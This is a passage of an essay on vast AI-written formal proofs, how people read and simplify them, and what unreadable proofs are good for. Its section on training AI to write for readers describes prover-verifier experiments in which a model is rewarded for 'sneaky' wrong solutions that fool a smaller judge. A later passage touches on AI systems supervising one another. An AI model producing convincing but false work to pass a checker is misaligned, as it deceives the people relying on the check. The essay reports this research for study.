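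However, adding axioms cannot shorten every long proof. Suppose a program could calculate, for each k, a length limit within which every provable statement of k symbols had a proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every string up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for systems of this strength, so no program can calculate such a limit. Every such system therefore has some provable statements whose shortest proofs are enormously longer than the statements themselves.

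### Whether famous theorems are among them

Yu and Jia cite the speed-up theorems and think it plausible that AI systems are producing proofs that nobody can compress much. The theorems give little support to this, because they show only that some statements have no short proof. Nobody would want to prove G except to make a point about proofs. The Riemann Hypothesis might also have only long proofs, but nothing in Gödel's argument makes that likely.

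Logicians have found more natural examples. Harvey Friedman described a statement about sequences of trees (networks without loops) that can be proved from the usual axioms for whole numbers, but only with a proof whose length is at least a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. With stronger axioms, the same statement has a short proof.

The pigeonhole principle is simpler still. If eleven pigeons share ten holes, some hole contains at least two of them, and a child can see why by counting. Many SAT solvers are based on a rule called resolution, which gives them no convenient way to count. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. The format used for the largest SAT certificates allows another kind of step that makes short pigeonhole proofs possible. A certificate can therefore be enormous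 because the proof rules don't suit the theorem, even if the theorem is easy, although nobody has found a short explanation of the Boolean Pythagorean triples result.

The proofs in these examples are long because they are written in a weak system. Lean's logic is about as strong as the standard axioms of set theory with some additions, so its users have nearly all the shortcuts that mathematicians use. If there is a 300-page argument for the Riemann Hypothesis, somebody could write it in Lean at some multiple of that length, not counting the earlier results it relies on.

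A proof can also be long because it lacks good lemmas. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas but much longer ones without them. Without lemmas, the length of the shortest proof of the kth theorem grows faster than 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ, or any fixed stack of exponentials. A lemma saves space because it can be proved once and used many times. The Claude agents' Fermat proof repeats one basic lemma in more than 300 files instead of reusing it, which is strong evidence that the proof is far from its minimum length, though the minimum might still be too long to read.

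Nobody has a practical way to calculate the length of a statement's shortest proof. Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Computer scientists now recognise this as a form of the P versus NP problem. In practice, mathematicians find out that a proof was longer than necessary when somebody writes a shorter one.

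### How people have shortened long proofs

Mathematicians reduced the number of configurations in the four-colour proof from 1,936 to 633 in about twenty years. They also simplified the argument that every map must contain one of them, which uses a method called discharging. In a map where exactly three countries meet at each corner, each country gets a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. Euler's formula implies that the total charge is always 12. Charge is then moved between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules that keep the total the same, so some country must end with a positive charge. The rules are designed so that this can happen only near one of the listed configurations. Appel and Haken needed more than 300 rules, while Robin Thomas and his colleagues needed 32.

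A person can learn 32 rules much more easily than 300, but the new proof still relies on a computer to check the 633 configurations. Twenty years of work made the human part clearer and the list shorter, but nobody found an argument that would make the list unnecessary.

Rewriting the proof of the classification of finite simple groups has also taken decades. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon planned a second-generation proof of about 5,000 pages, roughly half the length of the original. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, and the series was still unfinished. The original authors worked in parallel without knowing the final list of groups, so they proved some things more than once and used different methods for similar cases. The later authors knew the list from the start, so they could consider a smallest possible counterexample and assume that every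 simple group inside it was already on the list.

This is encouraging for AI-written proofs, which also contain a lot of duplication from agents working in parallel. But the experts rewriting the classification understood its strategy and still shortened it by only about half. The same reduction would leave the Riemann proof at 170,000 pages.

Peter Scholze's liquid tensor experiment is a better example of formalization making a proof clearer. Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen had been rebuilding parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuity, on algebraic foundations. Their work depended on a theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. Scholze had struggled with the proof for much of 2019 because he found it very hard to keep all the parts in his head at once, and he still had small doubts about it. In December 2020 he challenged others to check it with a proof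 assistant.

A team led by Johan Commelin verified the most difficult part in Lean within six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The original proof used a long sequence of algebraic objects, called a resolution, that was known to exist only through an abstract argument from another field. Commelin needed something he could write down explicitly in Lean, and he found a simpler substitute that made the abstract argument unnecessary. The team made such simplifications before it fully understood the proof. Scholze came to see that the argument works because it turns an awkward problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about integers. He called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

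The improvement probably came from people doing the formalizing, not from the formal language. People who have to write out every step by hand have a strong reason to look for an easier proof. An AI system that can write thousands of lines in an hour has much less need to look for one, and nobody learns anything while it writes them.

AI systems do sometimes simplify a proof when they translate it. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to formalize a proof about a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers with the same entry in row i, column j as in row j, column i. The claim is that the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The human proof first changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become zero. ChatGPT left out that step and used the symmetry of the table directly:

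Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation, and it doesn't check the argument they supplied. But ChatGPT's version would be more useful to a reader who wanted to know why the claim is true.

### Reading the Navier–Stokes proof

The 166-page prose proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 is the best test so far of whether people can understand a difficult AI-written argument. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean, according to Gamburd. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) asked several mathematicians about it two weeks later. They thought the theorem was correct, mainly because the Lean code had compiled, but had learned little from the paper. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University,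 who uses AI in his own research, said it was "not written for humans". Readers could not tell which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. He expected the proof to help the field after "some serious re-writing".

Tristan Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had overtaken his own work with Alpöge and he suspected the company of knowing more about that work than it admitted. But his complaint matches Gómez-Serrano's, and he also criticised the writing in his own AI-assisted papers, which he said he had been forced to rush out.

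The Lean code gave only limited help to readers stuck on the prose, because the two proofs differ in places. A reader who looked up a puzzling inequality in the code could find an argument for a different one. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Other mathematicians began to use the construction before anyone had fully understood it. Nine days after the release, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, examined why the proof needs an outside force. They identified two features of OpenAI's flow. It is perfectly symmetrical around an axis in a shrinking region near the singularity, and its average velocity around the axis grows at particular rates, which differ between directions. They proved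 that a flow with both features cannot become singular if the force is analytic. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere else. Zero is analytic, so the theorem also covers flows with no force.

Constantin and colleagues start from the older result that an analytic force makes the flow analytic in space at each moment before the supposed singularity. They rotate the flow around its axis and subtract the rotated flow from the original. The difference is zero in the symmetrical region and, because it is analytic, zero everywhere nearby, so the flow is symmetrical there too. They then magnify the flow near the supposed singularity and show that its speed stays finite.

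OpenAI's force avoids this because it is smooth but not analytic, so it can be zero in one place and non-zero next to it. Small adjustments to the construction therefore can't remove the force while keeping both features. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming a singularity with no force, but they had not yet released the data needed to check a key step, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. If they are right, their flow must lack at least one of the two features.

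Constantin and colleagues say they did not verify OpenAI's construction. An appendix to their paper lists the statements they took from it and where to find them. Another early paper, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), uses the construction's coordinates to revisit a known flow. It also takes the result as stated, a pattern *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out in the first follow-up papers. Mathematicians can evidently learn something from a proof by reading selected statements, but this doesn't tell them whether every part is right.

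Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University wrote the kind of exposition Gómez-Serrano had asked for. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) explains how to build a collapsing flow that nearly solves the equations. *Part II*, which followed in November, explains how to correct the errors. Lei and Ren aim to be "readable and accessible" and claim no original mathematics, though they introduce a new linear model to explain the core of the flow.

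The collapsing flow looks roughly the same at each moment, except that it becomes smaller and faster. It fails to satisfy the equations in a ring-shaped region around the axis, where some momentum is unaccounted for. The proof adds rapid oscillations, which Lei and Ren call pulses, to carry the missing momentum. If that momentum were treated as an outside force instead, the force would become infinite.

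An oscillating velocity averages to zero but can still carry momentum on average. Suppose the outward and circular parts of a pulse's velocity are both proportional to a cos(x), where a is the pulse's amplitude. The momentum carried outward depends on their product, which is proportional to a² cos²(x). Since cos²(x) averages 1/2, the average momentum transport is proportional to a²/2. One can therefore choose a to match the missing amount.

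The sign causes a difficulty, because a² is never negative. The proof uses two families of pulses in each place. If they carry momentum in directions c and d, the total is

a²c + b²d,

where the constant factors are part of c and d. With a² and b² both positive, the total always points somewhere between c and d. The missing momentum must therefore also point between them, and the collapsing flow has to satisfy a complicated-looking "cone condition" to ensure this. A reader who met that condition in the first half of the proof without knowing about the pulses would have no idea why it was there. Lei and Ren tell their readers early on that the second half needs it.

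The pulses leave smaller errors, which may point in any direction. To correct one, the proof changes an amplitude slightly, from a to a + e. Since

(a + e)² = a² + 2ae + e²,

the change in momentum is mostly 2ae, which can be positive or negative depending on the sign of e. The term e² is a still smaller error for the next round. Repeating such corrections leaves an error that fades faster than any power of the distance to the singularity. This remaining error is smooth, and it becomes the outside force.

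Lei and Ren also connect the method to convex integration, a technique mathematicians have used on fluids for years. Both cancel an error through the average effect of oscillations, but here the collapsing flow limits which oscillations are possible. Its shear amplifies each pulse until viscosity damps it. They distinguish the proof from the constructions of Alpöge and Buckmaster, where each layer of the flow amplifies a finer one.

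Their work shows that human experts could explain this AI-written proof within about two months. But their more readable version, in two parts, is more than 280 pages long, compared with 166 for the original. Lei and Ren also had a prose proof with theorem numbers and a visible plan, which nobody studying the Riemann proof has.

### What readers found in the million-line proofs

Before the Fermat and Riemann proofs, the largest AI-written formalization that mathematicians examined closely concerned Erdős's question about equal distances between points. OpenAI's model had disproved his conjecture in May. Kevin Buzzard writes in the Xena Project blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a company called Logical Intelligence formalized the whole argument within a week, assuming only one deep number theory theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Much of that proof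 belongs to global class field theory, which relates certain extensions of a number system to the system's own arithmetic. In 2025, Buzzard had thought formalizing it was a fantasy.

In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks under his direction. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, looked through it and found it "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but it had proofs of some very hard theorems of class field theory somewhere inside.

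An expert could recognise landmarks in a million lines of machine-written code partly because mathematicians have known the theorems for about a century. Most of the code presumably proves such background results, so a reader who already accepts them needs to understand only the new argument, which is short enough for an ordinary paper.

Counterexamples can be much shorter. In July, a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written document with a claimed answer to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a formal proof. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines of Lean, and he checked the statement and compiled the code in less than five minutes. He could have read the whole proof, but he was convinced without doing so.

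The Riemann proof may also contain a lot of known mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that its argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If so, specialists may recognise large parts of the code, as Buzzard did with the Erdős proof, and could concentrate on the rest. But known results combined in a new way can still be very hard to follow, and the code has no reliable labels showing which parts are new.

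Alpöge has said that the argument might become much simpler. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke, and that he apologised for the confusion. He had released only code because he didn't want to attach a badly written explanation to the problem and felt unable to write a readable one. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, adding that much of it might prove unnecessary. Alpöge knows the proof best, but he has not yet shown which parts are unnecessary.

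Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend the next few months looking for insights in the proof, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Torres's summary, thinks that distilling its ideas will take years. Both could be right, since somebody could find a useful idea in a few months without being able to explain the whole argument. The Navier–Stokes case is a reason for optimism, but the Riemann code has nearly 28 times as many lines as the Navier–Stokes code and no accompanying prose proof.

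### An axiom of human understandability

Yu and Jia propose a general requirement that long proofs should come with versions their readers can handle. They call it the human understandability meta-axiom. It is a rule about proofs, not a new assumption inside mathematics. Their definitions use the following symbols:

- P is a complete proof, and a is a verifier, which can be a person or a program.
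- β(a) is the verifier's budget of time, memory or mental effort.
- δ(a) is the greatest loss of meaning that the verifier will tolerate.
- D(P, Q) measures how far the meaning of another version, Q, differs from that of P.
- Φ_{c,d}(P) is a simplified version of P that costs at most c to check and differs from P by at most d.

The axiom requires that for every verifier a and every proof P, there are values c ≤ β(a) and d ≤ δ(a) for which

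Verify(a, Φ_{c,d}(P)) = true.

Every verifier can get a version of the proof that they have time to check, that is close enough to the original, and that they find acceptable. A specialist might have 1,000 hours and tolerate few omissions, while a student might have ten hours and accept a broad outline.

This is a sensible goal, but the formula depends on D, and Yu and Jia admit that they have no standard way to measure it. If we set D to zero for every pair of documents, the requirement is trivial, because a page with only the theorem's name counts as a perfect summary of 17 million lines, and any verifier that accepts that page satisfies the axiom. If we set D very high whenever a single step is missing, almost no summary qualifies. People who disagree about how much a reader needs to understand will therefore disagree about how to define D.

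The formula also applies to every proof and every positive budget, even one of ten seconds, so as a factual claim it is very unlikely to be true under any reasonable measure of meaning. Yu and Jia accept that some proofs may have no version that is both readable and faithful, and they suggest dividing mathematics into understandable and non-understandable parts. Under that division, the axiom works more like a definition of "understandable" than a rule for all proofs.

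They also describe how to produce the shorter versions. A formal proof has a branching structure, with each theorem depending on others, and their method replaces parts below a chosen depth with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, typically 64 characters long whatever the file's length. Changing a single letter in the file almost certainly changes the hash, so readers can confirm that a hidden part of the proof hasn't changed since its hash was published. They can't tell from the hash whether that part is correct, so a kernel must still check it, and they learn nothing about the mathematics.

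If we replaced the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a hash, we would have one familiar statement and 64 meaningless characters. If we kept the statements of Mazur's, Wiles's and Ribet's theorems and replaced only their proofs with hashes, we would have a good outline. The hashes are equally secure in both versions, but the second is better because somebody chose the right statements to keep, which a rule based on depth would not do. Mathematicians have always shortened proofs this way when they cite a known theorem.

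Yu and Jia also want people to regenerate proofs as software changes, so that later verifiers can still use them. They expected this to be easy for minor updates to Lean, but moving the Fermat proof between three such versions required thousands of repairs. Keeping a giant proof readable would also mean updating any explanations that refer to particular places in the code.

### Training AI systems to write for readers

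AI systems tend to produce what their training rewarded, so asking them for readable proofs may not be enough. In this field, training mainly rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, and, as Gamburd points out, the checker's result is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward readability in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model to solve school-level mathematics problems and a much smaller one to judge the solutions. The large model earned a reward for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The small model learned from both kinds of solution and became harder to fool, so the helpful solutions had to become easier to check.

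The researchers then gave people a limited time to judge the solutions. When a model had been trained only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its work as they did with less heavily trained models. Training with the small model made the helpful solutions easier for people to check, but accuracy was lower than a model could reach by training for correct answers alone.

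This is good evidence that training for correctness can make mathematical writing harder to follow, and that a small model can partly stand in for a human reader. But the problems were easy, and the readers only had to decide whether an answer was right, which a kernel already does for a formal proof. Any single step in the Boolean Pythagorean triples certificate is also easy to check, but that doesn't make the proof easy to understand.

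A later paper, *ProofOptimizer* (Gu et al., 2025), trained a model to shorten Lean proofs, using length as the reward. Lean checked that each shorter version was still valid, so the method needs no human judges. The model cut the length of AI-written proofs by 87 percent on mostly school-level competition problems, by 57 percent on harder problems from a university competition, and by 49 percent on another system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

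Even with these large reductions, the 13-million-line Fermat proof would still be very long. A 49 percent cut would leave about 133,000 pages, and an 87 percent cut would leave about 34,000. The actual reduction could be smaller, because the model trained on much shorter problems, or larger, because the Fermat proof is so repetitive.

Length is also a poor measure of clarity. Lean has tactics that search for a proof automatically, and one of them can sometimes replace fifty lines with a single word. This shortens the proof but removes lines that might have explained why the step is true. Lei and Ren's exposition improved on OpenAI's paper by explaining at greater length. Rewarding explanations that readers can use would avoid this problem, but nobody appears to have shown that it works for research-level proofs.

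So far, people have had to do much of the simplifying. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) is about an equation for fluid moving through porous ground. Claude first wrote an overly complicated proof that stayed close to the structure of earlier work. The three mathematicians then simplified it with many of their own ideas, some from convex integration, while Claude and another AI system kept track of the constants.

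## What a proof is good for when nobody understands it

Simplifying the Riemann proof may take years, but mathematicians could start using the theorem as soon as they trusted the check. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that many mathematicians doubt how useful AI-written proofs are if nobody can fully understand them. When people need only the fact that a theorem is true, a trustworthy certificate is as good as a clear explanation. But some uses need the ideas in the proof, which a person can't learn from knowing that the proof passed a check.

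### Uses that need only the truth

The mathematician Ken Ono puts the number of papers that assume the Riemann Hypothesis in the hundreds or thousands, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese summary of interviews that took place before the proof appeared. One of the results that depend on the hypothesis concerns counting primes. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to x with a function called li(x). If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

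√x · ln x / 8π.

For x equal to one million, this allows an error of about 550. The actual error is 130, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an anonymous fact-checking page. A computer can count the primes up to a million without the hypothesis, but people need it for numbers that no computer will reach, where patterns can break down. For example, the estimate is never too low for any x up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The Riemann Hypothesis limits the error at every size, whether or not anyone has read the proof.

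Testing whether a number is prime is a more practical example. Gary Miller described a fast test in 1976. For an odd number n, his method is to write n − 1 as 2ᵏd with d odd, choose a smaller number a, called the base, and calculate aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on up to aⁿ⁻¹, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. If n is prime, the list ends in 1, and its first 1 is at the start or directly after n − 1, because only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1. Any other pattern proves that n is composite.

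Take n = 561, where n − 1 = 2⁴ × 35. With base 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The first 1 comes after 67 instead of 560, so 561 is not prime. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

An unlucky base can fail to expose a composite number, so one has to try several, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis would limit how many. It extends the original hypothesis from the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, to related sums called Dirichlet L-functions. These multiply each term 1/nˢ by a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number. *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (Naru News, 2026) gives the example of dividing by 4, where the weight is 1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3, and 0 for even n.

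If n is composite, the bases that fail to expose it all lie in a set that leaves out some of the numbers sharing no factor with n. Multiplying two members of the set, modulo n, gives another member. Because of these two properties, we can choose weights that equal 1 throughout the set but not everywhere outside it. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, such weights cannot all equal 1 for the numbers up to 2(ln n)². Some base in that range must therefore lie outside the set and expose n. For a 1,024-bit number, ln n is about 710, so testing the bases up to about one million is enough.

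Miller's test may already have this guarantee, because Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched only for the original hypothesis, and Naru News noted on November 26 that they had certified nothing further. But according to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), two comparison programs matched all five of the library's main theorems, which cover every Dirichlet L-function, with their stated forms.

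The practical gain is small because programmers already have a faster method. Michael Rabin showed that at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to expose a composite number. If a program tries 40 bases at random, a composite number passes them all with probability at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in 10²⁴. Trying a million bases would rule out that error, but it would take about 25,000 times as long, and hardly anyone worries about an error so unlikely. People who want certainty have had other ways to get it since at least 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test that is fast in theory and needs no unproved hypothesis.

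The theorem doesn't threaten encryption either. People can run an algorithm without a proof that it works, so if the generalized hypothesis had implied a quick way to break codes, attackers could have tried it decades ago. Programmers could also have always run Miller's test with a million bases, and the certificate now gives them a guarantee about that method.

### Software that people rely on without reading its proof

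Proofs about software show more clearly that people can benefit from a proof they haven't read. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and devices (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a formal proof, about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a formal proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should.

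There is good evidence that CompCert's proof made the compiler more reliable. In a 2011 paper, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning, and they reported more than 325 bugs. In about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, they found mistakes only in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. A programmer who uses CompCert benefits from this reliability without knowing anything about the proof.

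People wrote and understood the seL4 and CompCert proofs, whereas nobody can yet claim to understand the Riemann proof. But users of seL4 and CompCert didn't rely on that understanding. If an AI system had written an unreadable proof that CompCert meets the same specification, the compiler would have been just as reliable.

Users still need to know what the specification leaves out. The original seL4 theorem assumes that the hardware works as described, so it doesn't rule out attacks that exploit how a processor guesses its next instructions. An engineer who mistakenly treats the proof as a guarantee against every attack would learn more from reading the theorem's assumptions than from reading the proof more carefully.

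Mathematicians relied on similar software when they checked the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared. Con-leche checks Lean proofs and has its own formal proof of correctness. People who ran it on Alpöge's code could benefit from that correctness proof without studying it.

### Uses that need the ideas

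A calculator can confirm that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) contrasts this with writing the list forwards and then backwards underneath, so that each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. The two lists together total 100 × 101, so one list totals half of that. Both methods establish the same fact, but only the second helps a reader add the numbers up to 200, or to any n, since it shows that the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

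Klainerman has a more advanced example. The uniformization theorem implies that one can stretch or shrink any smooth surface, by different amounts at different points but without changing angles, until its curvature is the same everywhere. A classical proof going back to Riemann uses complex numbers. A later one treats the amount of stretching as the unknown in a differential equation. Klainerman prefers the later proof because it suggests what to try in higher dimensions, where finding a similar rescaling is called the Yamabe problem. Richard Hamilton took the general approach further with an equation that gradually changes the shape of a space, and Grigori Perelman used it to prove the Poincaré conjecture. A mathematician who knew only that the uniformization theorem was true would have had no reason to think of any of this.

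Tristan Buckmaster similarly expects insight into the Navier–Stokes solution to give mathematicians a toolkit. Someone studying a different equation could use the oscillation method that Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren explain in their exposition, but would have little use for the theorem itself.

Mathematicians sometimes need more than the theorem but much less than the whole proof. Peter Constantin and his colleagues, for example, worked from a list of statements in OpenAI's paper and didn't verify the construction. An AI system therefore makes its proof more useful by stating the main lemmas clearly, even if the arguments between them are unreadable.

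Mathematicians may also value a problem mainly for what they expect to learn by solving it. Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The certificate shows only that some argument works, so experts have to examine the argument to find out whether it contains anything new.

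They have done this for a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI announced in October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that its proof combines many things people had toyed with but not managed to put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it is completely different. If he is right, the most valuable part of that proof may be an idea nobody has yet extracted from the code.

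### What the Fermat proof adds

The Claude agents' formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was of little use to number theorists, who already believed the theorem and understood its proof. For that reason, Kevin Buzzard thought the formal version added nothing to the mathematics.

According to The Next Web, he is much more impressed by what the project shows about formalization. He wrote that if AI agents can turn thousands of pages of mathematics into checked code so quickly, people will start to formalize modern research as it appears. On this view, the proof is valuable mainly as an experiment that tested a method on a very large argument. It was sensible to choose an argument that experts already trusted, because a failure would have pointed to a fault in the method rather than the mathematics.

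OpenAI reported solving ten open problems in August for roughly $2,000 each. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that this money buys evidence of capability, which is worth something only while independent mathematicians can judge it. He also asks how many problems the company's system tried and failed to solve. The number matters because ten solutions from eleven attempts would be far more impressive than ten from a thousand. Anthropic's account of Fermat is more informative on this point because it describes the failed attempts.

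### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers have tried to say what a reader gets from a good proof besides knowing that the theorem is true. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the object it is about, and that changing the object while keeping the argument gives a new theorem.

A proof can show why a result is true, as one proof that √2 is irrational does. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². The two therefore cannot be equal. The same argument works with 3, 5 or any other prime in place of 2, so the reader learns that the result comes from the way whole numbers factorise.

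One could apply Steiner's test to a giant formal proof by changing an assumption and checking which lemmas fail in Lean. This would show where the proof depends on the assumption, though somebody would still have to work out why. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that no proof is explanatory in itself, because whether it explains anything depends on what the reader wanted to know. This seems especially true of long proofs. A specialist may want to know how the Riemann proof gets past the obstacle that stopped everyone else, while a student may want to know why zeros have anything to do with primes.

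Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in whole theories instead of single proofs. He thought people explain more when they derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument. By that standard, the Riemann proof explains a good deal if a few patterns account for most of its 17 million lines. Nobody knows yet whether they do, and if the proof instead needs a new trick every few pages, it explains very little.

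Kitcher also described mathematics as a practice with five parts: a language, a set of accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions that people consider important, and standards for judging the work. Progress can change any of them. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, build on this scheme and ask what mathematicians had acquired when the Lean communities certified the Riemann proof. They argue that mathematicians could now give public grounds for accepting the theorem, but still had to explain why the argument works and where its ideas might lead. In Kitcher's terms, the certificate enlarged the set of accepted statements and left the other four parts much as they were.

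Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding gives a more practical test. He argues that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. Someone who understands OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction can see at once that it would fail if the missing momentum pointed in a direction that the two families of pulses couldn't cover. To find this out, a person who had only run the Lean check would have to change the code and wait for an error.

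Whether a theory passes De Regt's test depends partly on the skills of the people who use it. A proof that experts find intelligible today could therefore become unintelligible if universities stopped teaching the skills it requires.

### Why understanding is worth having

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. Someone with a certified theorem has much better grounds than a lucky guess, but is still like a traveller who knows only one road. Someone who understands the proof is like a traveller with a map, who can also get to other towns or find a way round when a flood closes the road. Most practical arguments for understanding are likewise about what people will be able to do when they face a problem that the theorem doesn't cover.

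Understanding also helps people notice certain mistakes. A kernel is far better at checking individual steps, but people are more useful when every step is correct and the conclusion still fails in practice. Park gives the example of a bridge that collapses although the mathematics behind its design was valid. Investigators have to work out what the engineers' model left out, and the kernel can't find it because it checks only what is in the file.

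Park extends this to supervising AI. He wants people who can look at a long chain of machine reasoning and explain what it does and does not establish. This is a good reason to keep experts now, but it assumes that people will keep catching things that machines miss. According to Head Topics, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that he hopes AI will surpass people at interpreting proofs as well as at finding them. If it does, one AI system might supervise another better than a person could. But people who understood nothing could not tell whether that supervision was working, which is a reason to keep some human experts even if they are rarely right when they disagree with the machines.

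Many mathematicians value understanding for its own sake. Alex Kontorovich told the same interviewers that he does mathematics because he wants to understand. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that he would not regard a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for himself. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports James Maynard's reaction to the real proof. He was "super excited" to see the problem solved, but a solution by AI seemed "slightly unsatisfying" to him, and he pointed out that nobody has a full understanding of the argument so far.

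De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that above all it must give them insight. On that definition, the Riemann code is not a proof. But this definition isn't evidence that insight is valuable, because people who don't already value insight have no reason to adopt the definition. The better evidence is that mathematicians such as William Thurston and David Bessis, who had every professional reason to count theorems, came to care more about understanding.

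### The comparison with medicine and engineering

A sceptic can reply that people make good use of things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they work. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years when John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before physicists had a theory of heat that explained the engines' limits. The sceptic would conclude that a number theorist can likewise use a theorem whose proof nobody understands.

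The comparison with an unexplained drug works for uses that need only the truth of a theorem, and it understates the sceptic's case. A clinical trial shows what happened to its participants, and the next patient may react differently, whereas a theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions. So if the proof was checked soundly and an engineer has read the theorem's statement, she takes less risk by relying on an unread proof than a doctor does by prescribing an unexplained drug.

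The comparison works less well when people want something new. Vane's discovery helped to explain why aspirin irritates the stomach, and it led researchers to look for painkillers that would not. They found some, although Merck withdrew one, Vioxx, in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Researchers knew where to look because they knew how aspirin works, but only trials and experience could show whether the new drugs were safe. Mathematicians could similarly use ideas from one proof to guess the next theorem, and a kernel to check its proof.

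People also want different things from medicine and pure mathematics. A patient wants the pain to stop, and an unexplained drug can do that. The Riemann Hypothesis has few direct uses, and most experts already believe it. Daniel Litt told the interviewers that a proof too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime would increase mathematicians' confidence in the hypothesis but wouldn't change their lives very much. Leonardo de Moura was more positive and said that a well-checked proof would be a major achievement even if nobody could understand it at first. It would certainly matter a great deal to mathematicians whose papers assume the hypothesis. A hospital can do its job without ever learning how its anaesthetics work, but it is much harder to say that a mathematics department has done its job if it never learns why the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

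### Whether the public should pay for people who understand

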